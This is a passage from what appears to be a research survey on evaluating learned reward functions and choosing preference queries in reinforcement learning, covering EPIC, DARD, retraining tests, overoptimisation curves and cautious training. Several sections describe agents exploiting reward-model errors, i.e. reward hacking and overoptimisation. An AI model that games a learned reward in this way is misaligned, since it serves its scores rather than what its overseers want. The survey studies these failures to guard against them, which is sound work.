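The correlation can also be misleading when the learned reward is perfectly good. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Most of the added terms cancel along a trajectory, leaving $-\Phi$ of the starting state and a final term that discounting shrinks towards zero. The agent cannot change where it started, so the best policy stays the same. But when runs start in different states, the leftover term varies between runs and can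 change the correlation to almost any value. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) converts this correlation into a distance between 0 and 1, and reports a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards in a simple movement task.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares two reward functions without training a policy. It removes the shaping from both functions before comparing them. The calculation has four steps.

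1. Choose a coverage distribution of transitions, for example those made by a policy that acts at random. Also choose a distribution of states and one of actions, usually taken from the same data.
2. Replace each reward with its canonical form. Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

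3. Compute the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution.
4. Convert it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

Consider an environment with two states, A and B, where the true reward is 1 for arriving in B and 0 for arriving in A. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and shape the reward with $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=10$. The two states are equally likely in every distribution.

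| Transition | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the shaped reward, the average reward over next states is 5 from A and −5 from B, and the overall average is 0. The canonical reward for moving from A to B is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The raw rewards have a correlation of 0.71 and a distance of 0.38, but the EPIC distance is zero.

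A small EPIC distance $D$ limits regret if the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the best policies for the true and learned rewards make. Gleave and colleagues prove that the best policy for the learned reward loses at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2D/(1-\gamma)$ in true return, where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. $K$ must be large enough that the probability of either policy making a given transition at any time step is at most $K$ times that transition's coverage probability. If one of the policies makes a transition half the time at some step, and the coverage data include it once in 10,000, then $K$ is at least 5,000. If the data never include it, the theorem gives no bound. Fluri and colleagues exploit essentially this gap in the data.

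Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where the agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. They designed one of the rewards, Mirage, to make EPIC give a wrong result. Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, which gives more reward than the goal. The other rewards were learned by regression on true reward values, from comparisons, and by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations. Returns nearer zero are better.

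| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

When evaluated only on random behaviour or only on expert behaviour, Mirage looks better than any of the learned rewards, although the policy trained on it does worst. Evaluating on a mixture of the two shows that Mirage is a poor reward, because the mixture includes trajectories that go round the wall and then stray from the goal.

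### DARD

EPIC samples states independently when it computes a reward function's canonical form, so it often evaluates rewards on impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis et al., 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No such transition appears in training, so the learned reward for it can take any value, and errors on these transitions can distort the EPIC distance.

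Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment's dynamics:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

$S'$ is now a state that could follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that could follow $s'$. The rest of the calculation is the same. Shaping still cancels, and almost all the transitions are possible.

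On a version of the Reacher arm task, a policy trained on a reward learned from comparisons had a true return of 32.8, while one trained on a reward learned by regression had a true return of 82.3. With random coverage, EPIC nevertheless gave the comparison-based reward a smaller distance from the true reward (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ranked the two correctly, with 0.064 for the comparison-based reward and 0.050 for the regression-based one, but this difference is small given the gap in return. DARD distances are also not comparable across tasks. In a navigation task among bouncing balls, the comparison-based reward had a larger DARD distance than in Reacher (0.110), but its policy did slightly better than one trained on the true reward.

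DARD relies on the dynamics staying roughly the same, so it suits new starting states better than changed dynamics. It is also sensitive to noise when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as in robot tasks with very short time steps. Both distances need the true reward or a trusted substitute, so they are mostly limited to benchmarks.

### Training a fresh policy

The most direct test is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure the policy's true return. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and describe two ways it can mislead. A policy may do badly because the reinforcement learning algorithm failed, even though the learned reward was right. A policy may also achieve a high true return even though the learned reward was wrong. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the model ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent still goes to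 A, so the error appears only if A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

The result also depends on which policy the experimenter tests. In an online system, the policy and the reward model are trained together, so a policy that learned from earlier versions of the reward model may perform well even if the final version could not train a good policy from scratch. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policy trained alongside the demonstration-based reward in the table had a true return of −5.4, while a policy trained from scratch on the finished reward had a true return of −27.3.

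McKinney and colleagues studied this by comparing two policies. The first, called the sampler, trained alongside the reward model. When it had finished, they froze the reward model and trained a new, randomly initialised policy on it, called the relearner. They then compared the true returns of the two. Their main environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A simulated teacher answered 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, spread over 50 rounds, and made some random errors. The researchers kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, for totals of up to eight million steps. For each total they trained ten reward models, with five relearners on each.

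More training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. In an example with eight million steps, the judged segments were mostly high-reward, while in one with a million steps their rewards were spread more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the relearners did worse because the buffer contained too little clumsy running. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the mix of segments directly.

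Their second environment was a 20 × 20 grid divided into an inside and an outside half by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying inside, so samplers seldom visited the outside and the reward model was poorly constrained there. The researchers computed each relearner as a near-optimal policy for the finished reward model instead of training it. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing, because their policies led to unfamiliar states where the predicted reward was falsely high. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' performance hardly changed.

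The measures do not always agree. In a smaller grid world, the EPIC distance from the true reward grew after 400,000 steps of sampler training, but the relearners did not get worse. All these environments are simple, and the labels came from a program.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. It uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function, then trains new policies on the corrected function. These policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for far more steps than the repair process had used. Training a new policy therefore tests a reward function only for the length of training used in the test.

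### Transfer to new starting states

In a transfer test, the experimenter freezes the reward model, changes the distribution of starting states, and trains or plans a policy in the changed environment. The policy is again measured by its true return. Reddy and colleagues built this kind of shift into their test environment. The experimenter must be able to restart the environment in unusual states and must know the true reward.

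New starting states may make the task harder, so a lower return does not by itself mean that the reward model failed. The remedy is to train another policy on the true reward from the same new states. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use a ratio of this kind for language models:

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained on the learned reward, and $\pi^*$ is the policy trained in the same way on the true reward. A value of 1 means the learned reward was as useful as the true one, and a negative value means training made the policy worse.

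The reference policy can be imperfect. When Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their maze, which changes the dynamics but not the starting states, the policy trained on the true reward had a return of −6.6, while the one trained on the comparison-based reward had −5.0. A learned reward cannot be more correct than the true one, so the difference reflects how well the policies trained. Repeating the training several times for each reward makes it easier to recognise differences that arise this way.

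### Overoptimisation curves

An overoptimisation curve plots true reward against the amount of optimisation, so it shows where the reward model's errors begin to reduce true reward. A single return does not show whether optimisation stopped before or after that point. A simple way to draw the curve is best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned score. Increasing $n$ increases the amount of optimisation. The averages below were calculated for random samples from the 1,000 behaviours. Percentiles run from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

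| Samples | Chance of including one of the ten worst | Percentile by learned score | Percentile by true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10% | 91 | 82 |
| 30 | 26% | 97 | 72 |
| 100 | 63% | 99 | 37 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9 | 1 |

With ten samples the reward model is useful, and with 1,000 it is disastrous. Its pairwise accuracy is 98% throughout.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves for language models. A reward model with six billion parameters, called the gold model, stood in for people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models learned from 90% of these, and the researchers optimised against them using best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning. They measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far a policy has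 moved from the initial one. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. The gold reward, relative to the initial policy, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted its form on data up to $n=1{,}000$ and confirmed it at $n=60{,}000$. Training the reward models on more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they were barely better than chance. One pass over four times as much data helped substantially, whereas four passes over the same data gave no improvement.

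Aouad and colleagues work out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons $M$. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is now the limit on the KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With $p=1$ and no tight limit on divergence, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the bound by only 37%. Their experiments over this range fitted the square-root-logarithmic form closely, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

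Better queries might avoid this slow growth, but the theory does not show that they would. It assumes that nobody uses information about rewards to choose the pairs, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. It also treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. A reward model that learned a general penalty for leaving the road could do better.

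### How well accuracy predicts policy performance

Benchmarks for language reward models mostly report accuracy, and several studies have checked whether it predicts the quality of the resulting policy. How well it does so depends on how the policy uses the scores. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on several tasks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and task performance. They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores roughly predicted policy quality among the weakest of these, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different versions of a language model, even two built on the same base model, and it also dropped when their training prompts differed. Reward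 models near the top of the benchmark often failed to improve a policy with a different starting point.

Wen and colleagues found a smaller difference between the two uses. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and their ratio was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning moved the policy further towards high-reward answers, and accuracy on pairs containing such answers predicted its results better.

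More recent studies report even weaker correlations. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy and performance after reinforcement learning. On one benchmark, all the reward models had accuracies between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that a correlation would be hard to detect. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and found correlations below 0.4, some of them negative.

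They explain part of this by considering which errors affect training. Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, generally make an output less likely if it scores below the policy's current average, so misranking two such outputs often does no harm. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even help, because the policy might otherwise settle on it and take very long to find a better one. Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy to ignore errors in which every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. They also prove that errors on initially improbable outputs have little effect over a limited period of training, although the outputs must be rarer for this to hold over a longer period. The ten worst behaviours in the example may therefore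 do no damage in a short training run but ruin a longer one.

### What a fair test of synthetic queries must hold fixed

To show that synthetic queries help, an experiment has to compare them with real queries while keeping four other things the same.

The first measure of labelling effort is the number of judgements, reported with what the judge has to do for each one. A person who labels every step of a 50-step trajectory gives 50 answers, while a person who compares two such trajectories gives one. Counting each task as one query would favour step-by-step labels. Judging time is a useful second measure, since strange generated behaviour may take longer to understand.

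Both methods also need access to the same data. If the generator learned from recordings that include states the baseline never saw, the benefit may come from the recordings. The baseline should therefore be able to choose real segments from the same recordings, and any extra environment steps should count against the method that uses them. In McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons each differed greatly in quality because the samplers that supplied the data had trained for different lengths of time.

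The experimenter should test both methods on the same shift and define it before seeing the results. If the designer of the generator knows that test runs will start on the grass, the generator can produce synthetic segments set there, and the experiment then measures the benefit of knowing the test conditions in advance. Giving the baseline real segments from the grass would show how much of the gain comes from that knowledge.

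Finally, each finished reward should be tested with the same policy learner, initial policy, training length and tuning effort. Each also needs several runs, because a single good result may be luck. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compared rewards using three learning algorithms, a grid of settings for each, and ten random seeds. That much training is feasible in a small environment but rarely in a large one, where a more realistic minimum is to train several fresh policies per reward model and one on the true reward for reference.

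## How far do better real segments and cautious training go?

Synthetic queries have to beat two simpler kinds of remedy: choosing more useful segments of real behaviour to show the judge, and training more cautiously on the judgements already collected.

### Asking throughout training

Christiano and colleagues tested their system by removing one component at a time. In one version, they collected every query at the beginning of training, when the agent was still clumsy. A program answered the queries, 700 for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. The resulting agents did poorly. Because the agent's behaviour changed as it trained, the reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to strange results.

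In Pong, players bat a ball back and forth and score when the opponent misses. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. A likely reason is that a beginner loses many points and wins few, so early clips contain much more evidence about losing than about winning. More comparisons of the same early play would also have contained little evidence about winning.

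Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy trains. They gradually reduced the rate of queries, so that it halved each time the total training time doubled. Each doubling therefore added roughly the same number of new judgements. This gave the agent a reasonable reward model early and left some queries for behaviour that appeared later. Human raters did not follow the schedule exactly, and the researchers suspected that uneven labelling had concentrated some labels in narrow parts of the state space.

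Collecting fresh feedback is still standard practice. *PrefPI* (2026), which steers policies towards behaviour they rarely produce at first, updates its reward models with new judgements every round for the same reason.

### Query-policy misalignment

An algorithm that keeps asking for preferences must still choose which segments to ask about. Algorithms such as *PEBBLE* keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the policy learns, and choose queries from both old and recent behaviour. Besides sampling at random or by disagreement between reward models, Lee and colleagues describe coverage-based sampling, which spreads the queries out so that no candidate pair is far from one the judge sees.

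Elaborate rules for choosing queries often do little better than random choice. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest that this happens because a query can improve the reward model in regions that the current policy does not visit, and so do little to improve the policy. They call this query-policy misalignment.

One example is an agent that has to cross a flat square to reach a goal in the corner. The teacher answered only eight comparisons of five-step segments. Random selection and selection by disagreement both tended to pick segments away from the agent's current paths. Choosing recent segments produced a much better policy from the same number of answers.

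A simple bound supports the idea. Suppose that the learned reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Suppose also that the estimate of future learned reward, known as the Q-function, is wrong by at most $\alpha$ on average there. The average error in the estimated true value is then at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha,$$

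where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to 1 to the error in value. Accuracy where the policy spends its time therefore matters a great deal. But the bound covers only the current policy's behaviour, and an improved policy will do something different.

Their remedy selects queries at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It also takes half of the policy's training data from these trajectories and half from the full replay buffer, so the policy learns more from behaviour on which the reward model has recent feedback. It then cuts each judged pair of segments into shorter pairs with the same label.

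The table compares this method with *PEBBLE* and with SURF, which also labels unjudged pairs with the reward model's confident predictions. The last column gives scores for an agent trained on the true reward. Scores are average true returns, except for door opening, where they are success rates.

| Task | Comparisons | *PEBBLE* | SURF | Hu and colleagues | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
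| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Door opening | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

The method had the highest average of the three preference-based methods in all 15 combinations of task and budget that Hu and colleagues report. Some of the differences are too small to mean much with five runs each. On a door-unlocking task, for example, its success rate was 80% and *PEBBLE*'s was 74%, each with a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points. The humanoid still performed poorly with only 5,000 comparisons, despite better selection.

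The comparison in the table combines three changes, but a separate test supports choosing recent segments. Adding only this change to *PEBBLE* considerably improved performance on three walking and running tasks. Taking 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer made the full method perform worse.

However, concentrating queries on recent behaviour could narrow the preference buffer, which McKinney and colleagues suspected had made their reward models worse for training new agents. The scores in the table do not show how well a new policy would do, because they come from policies that trained alongside their reward models. Heo et al., in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, warn that such queries alone can give overly local guidance, with the model overfitting to early feedback. Their method selectively resets the reward model and its Q-function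 during training.

### Proximal Policy Exploration

As a policy improves, it needs accurate rewards for behaviour slightly beyond what it currently does. In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual query methods neglect the limited coverage of the preference buffer. They found that reward models reliably judged trajectories like those in the buffer but failed on unfamiliar ones that the policy reached by exploring. Failures close to the current policy do the most damage because they directly misguide its next update.

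The Proximal Policy Exploration method has two parts. The first uses out-of-distribution detection to extend exploration into regions near the current policy that the buffer represents poorly. In the driving example, a policy that keeps to the road might start cutting corners after its next update, so footage of the car straying slightly onto the verge would be more useful now than footage of it crossing a distant field.

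The second part mixes familiar and unfamiliar trajectories in the queries to widen coverage without making the reward model worse on behaviour it already scores accurately. The driving example shows why a mixture can be better than only familiar or only unfamiliar pairs. The true reward is again $p-4o$, where $p$ is progress and $o$ is time off the road, and the budget is 100 comparisons. Each familiar pair contains two on-road segments that differ by 1 in progress. Each unfamiliar pair compares ($p=5$, $o=1$) with ($p=2$, $o=0$). The table gives approximate standard errors for the two learned weights.

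| Share of unfamiliar pairs | Error in progress weight | Error in off-road weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.23 | Undetermined |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 1.01 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 1.53 |
| 100% | Undetermined | Undetermined |

With only unfamiliar pairs, the answers show only the combined effect of three units of progress and one unit of off-road time, not how much each contributes. Familiar pairs show the value of progress, so the unfamiliar pairs can then show the effect of leaving the road. In this example, the estimate of the off-road weight is most precise when about a quarter of the pairs are unfamiliar. The best share will differ between tasks, and a neural network will not follow this calculation exactly.

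This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that queries from the whole replay buffer reduced performance. Much of the past behaviour in that buffer was no longer relevant to the policy. Proximal Policy Exploration instead targets behaviour that the preference buffer covers poorly but that is close to what the policy does now.

Zhu and colleagues report that their method used both feedback and environment steps more efficiently than the baselines on continuous control tasks. Better coverage could explain this, but exploration can also help a policy even when the reward is already correct. Training new policies on the finished reward models would help separate the two effects, because the new policies would not benefit directly from the original agent's exploration.

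### Exploring with a population

A single policy may produce too little variety even when it explores. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, argue that Hu and colleagues' method exploits the current reward model too heavily, which can leave blind spots and trap the agent in a poor solution. The agent repeats behaviour that the model already rewards highly, so its segments become more alike and each new comparison provides less information.

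Their method trains several policies on one shared reward model. One of them, the anchor, maximises the learned reward alone. The others also receive a bonus for being recognisable. A separate network, the discriminator, tries to work out from a state which policy visited it, and policy $i$ trains on

$$\hat r(s,a)+\lambda\ln q(i\mid s).$$

Here $q(i\mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to policy $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus. The logarithm is $\ln(1/3)$, or −1.10, when three policies visit a state equally often, and rises towards zero when only policy $i$ visits it. The bonus therefore favours policies that visit different states, and the judge compares segments from different policies.

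A policy receives the bonus only while its learned return is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the anchor's, so that it doesn't pursue variety for its own sake. If the anchor's return is 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.8, a policy with a return of 85 receives the bonus, while one with a return of 70 trains on the learned reward alone until its return reaches 80.

In navigation and simulated-robot experiments, Driss and colleagues found that the population explored preferences more effectively when the reward was complex and coped much better with unreliable answers. Their simulated teacher gave inconsistent labels when two segments had similar returns, and a diverse population produces fewer such pairs. However, the threshold depends on the learned return, so if the reward model scores an excellent behaviour far too low, a policy that finds it will lose its bonus and be trained to move away from it.

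### Exploring where judged behaviour is common

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also looks for segments that are easy to tell apart, but selects them from a single agent's record. It measures how tightly a robot hand's positions cluster within each segment, since tight clustering means the hand barely moved, and keeps pairs with more movement. A person could find it hard to choose between two clips of a stationary hand, even if the reward models' predictions for them differ. From the pairs it keeps, the method chooses those in which the main directions of motion differ.

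A second component guides exploration by giving the agent extra reward for positions with a high ratio $f_P/f_E$, where $f_P$ is how common a position is in the preference data and $f_E$ is how common it is in the agent's wider experience. This bonus fades as training goes on. The agent therefore returns to places that are common in the preference data but that it has seldom visited. A position absent from the preference data has a ratio near zero and earns little or no bonus, so this is almost the opposite of seeking behaviour that the preference buffer lacks.

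Ni and colleagues tested the method on six simulated manipulation tasks by adding it to PEBBLE and to MRN, which adjusts its reward model according to how well the Q-function performs. They also included RUNE, which rewards the agent for visiting states where reward models disagree.

| Method | Average success after 500,000 steps | Average success after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| *PEBBLE* | 48% | 53% |
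| Hu and colleagues | 45% | 53% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| RUNE | 56% | 60% |
| *SENIOR* with *PEBBLE* | 76% | 86% |
| *SENIOR* with MRN | 88% | 97% |

These gains are large, but recent segments are not always the better choice. In the table, Hu and colleagues' method was no better than *PEBBLE* on average. It did better at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but worse at closing a window (26% against 60%).

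The experiments used a simulated teacher that compares true rewards, so no pair is hard to judge. Sparing people difficult comparisons was a main reason for the selection rule, but it cannot explain the gains in the table. Those gains must come from more informative pairs, better exploration or both. Each task also has a fixed objective, so success on it does not show that the reward model would transfer to new starting states.

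### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

The methods so far use new judgements, but a cautious learner can also reduce the harm from errors in the judgements it already has. For example, it can train several reward models and average their scores, since an error in one may not appear in the others. Christiano and colleagues trained each of their three networks on a different random sample of the comparisons. Averaging prevented the worst failures in McKinney and colleagues' grid world.

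An average can still be too high. Suppose that five reward models for driving agree about progress but, having seen only on-road footage, have off-road weights of 2, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −2. Their scores for the short cut ($p=5$, $o=3$) are 11, 6.5, 5, 3.5 and −1. The average is 5, so a policy trained on it would choose the short cut over the safe route, which every model scores as 4. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises disagreement:

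$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}=\text{mean}(\hat r_i)-k\,\text{sd}(\hat r_i).$$

With $k=1$, the short cut's score falls to about 1.1, while the safe route keeps its score of 4. The policy now stays on the road even though no one has judged an off-road segment.

The penalty works only if the models disagree where they are wrong. If all five had started with an off-road weight of zero, they would all still give a score of 5, and there would be no penalty. Driss and colleagues found that ensembles of neural reward models quickly lose their diversity. When they gave each policy in a population its own reward model instead of a diversity bonus, the resulting paths overlapped heavily, and the population behaved much like Hu and colleagues' single agent. These experiments tested ensembles for exploration, but the same lack of disagreement would weaken a penalty.

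Disagreement can therefore be used to encourage either exploration or caution. RUNE adds it to the reward so that the agent investigates uncertain states, and *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) directs exploration with ensembles that predict rewards, dynamics and future value. A cautious method subtracts the disagreement so that the agent avoids uncertain states. An online system may benefit from exploring while it can still query the judge, then becoming cautious once the feedback ends.

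### Limiting confidence in rewards and values

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses overconfidence in both the reward model and the policy's Q-function. It changes the reward model because the usual loss favours ever more extreme scores. If a judge always prefers one segment to another, that loss keeps falling as the difference between their scores grows.

They therefore replace each certain label with a slightly uncertain one. A label of 1 becomes $1-\varepsilon$, and a label of 0 becomes $\varepsilon$. For a single pair, the loss is then lowest when the preferred segment's score is higher by exactly

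$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the difference is 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% probability. Christiano and colleagues similarly assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This limits the loss from a surprising answer to about 3.0, but the loss on a pair with a consistent answer still falls as the difference grows.

Smoothing the labels reduces overfitting, but it can't supply missing information. If each on-road pair differs by 1 in progress and the judge always prefers more progress, smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.1$ gives a progress weight of 2.2. The off-road weight still has no effect on the loss. If it starts at zero, the model will prefer the short cut to the safe route with probability 0.90. Without smoothing, that probability would approach 1, but the policy would choose the short cut in both cases.

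Bai and colleagues change how the policy is trained because the Q-function can overestimate the value of actions the agent has never tried. Ordinary training may use these estimates as targets for earlier states, which spreads the errors. They train an additional, conservative Q-function whose targets use only actions recorded in the replay buffer, and penalise the policy for departing from the actions this function favours. They prove that in a finite environment, the conservative estimate converges to a value no higher than the ordinary one, and that the two are equal if the data include every state and action.

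A conservative Q-function protects the policy from transitions unlike those in the replay buffer, but not from transitions unlike those in the preference buffer. The agent may have recorded thousands of off-road transitions that no judge saw. If the reward model overrates them, the conservative Q-function learns from the inflated rewards. Its estimate is a lower bound on the ordinary estimate for the learned reward, so it can still exceed the true return.

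Performance was still strong. Each score below is the method's result divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and each group has three tasks.

| Tasks | *PEBBLE* | SURF | MRN | *STAR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated locomotion | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Robotic manipulation | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

Bai and colleagues used a simulated teacher for these tasks, with as few as 100 comparisons. They also trained on recorded data with preferences from real people. There, their method averaged 58.7 on four maze datasets, compared with 55.9 for the best earlier preference-based method and 58.8 for an agent trained on the true reward. Much of the loss from scarce feedback on familiar benchmarks may therefore be recoverable without new queries, so a comparison with *PEBBLE* alone cannot show that a method's synthetic queries are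 better than regularisation.

### Avoiding behaviour and learning to judge it

Cautious training discourages unfamiliar behaviour without giving the reward model any evidence about whether that behaviour is good. Suppose the judge in the driving example has no objection to leaving the road. The short cut is then worth 5 and the safe route 4, but the policy with the uncertainty penalty still takes the safe route. It would do the same if leaving the road were disastrous. Asking the judge to compare the two routes once would provide evidence about which case is true.

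Penalties on distance from the data have the same limitation. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, note that the KL penalty commonly used for language models excludes policies far from the dataset but still lets the policy exploit errors in the reward model. The penalty can therefore rule out a better policy if it is strict, or allow harmful behaviour if it is loose.

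Caution is still useful when a mistake would be serious or no judge is available. But it depends on predicting which behaviour is unfamiliar, and that prediction can fail, as it did with Tien and colleagues' classifier.

### Behaviour the agent cannot record

Selecting real segments can teach the reward model about a behaviour only if the agent has produced it. Suppose that one segment in 1,000 shows the car leaving the road. A random set of 100 comparisons shows 200 segments and has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. A good acquisition function can do better, because a record of 10,000 segments would contain about ten, but it can't find any if the car has never left the road.

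Exploration can add missing behaviour, but some skills are hard to discover. In the Atari driving game Enduro, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent seldom passed other cars by acting at random. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people preferred clips that showed any progress towards passing, so the agent could learn before it had succeeded. This works when there are partial successes to compare, but it is less useful for a sudden failure, because the behaviour before it may look normal.

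Starting the agent in unusual states would also widen the range of segments, if the experimenter can set the state directly. Christiano and colleagues did not assume this, and noted that the agent could not reach a randomly chosen state in their complex tasks. Setting the state is often possible in a simulator if someone knows which states to choose, but on a physical robot it may be slow, expensive or dangerous.

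Safety also limits which real segments experimenters can collect. A car could drive towards pedestrians, and a robot could swing its arm at a patient's head, but no responsible experimenter would let them do so to obtain a comparison. People can readily judge such outcomes, but recording one would require the agent to produce it. Bringing the agent closer to danger in small steps would give the reward model some information, but the model would still have to extrapolate across the final steps.

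## How can a query be built from scratch to be informative?

Simulation can produce clips that would be too dangerous to record, such as a car driving towards pedestrians. It is hard to choose which of the countless possible clips to build. Much of the work on this problem comes from robotics and concerns reward functions with only a few weights, for which researchers can calculate how informative a query would be.

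### Pools and continuous spaces

Pool-based selection scores a fixed set of candidate queries and shows the judge the best one, so the judge never sees a query from outside the set. Query synthesis instead searches over the starting states and actions that define trajectories. In a driving simulator used by several of the studies below, five steering values and five acceleration values determine what the car does, so 20 numbers define a pair of trajectories from a given starting state. An optimiser can adjust these numbers in small steps to make the query more informative, and the simulator's dynamics turn each set of actions into a trajectory the simulated car can follow.

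### Volume removal

Most of this work builds on the method in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). The method assumes that the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of features the learner can compute, such as speed and distance from other cars. The weights $w$ are unknown, so the learner keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible weights. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number does not change which trajectory is better, so the belief covers only weight vectors of length 1 or less.

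Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, describe how the method chooses each query.

1. Draw a large number of weight vectors from the current belief. Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000.
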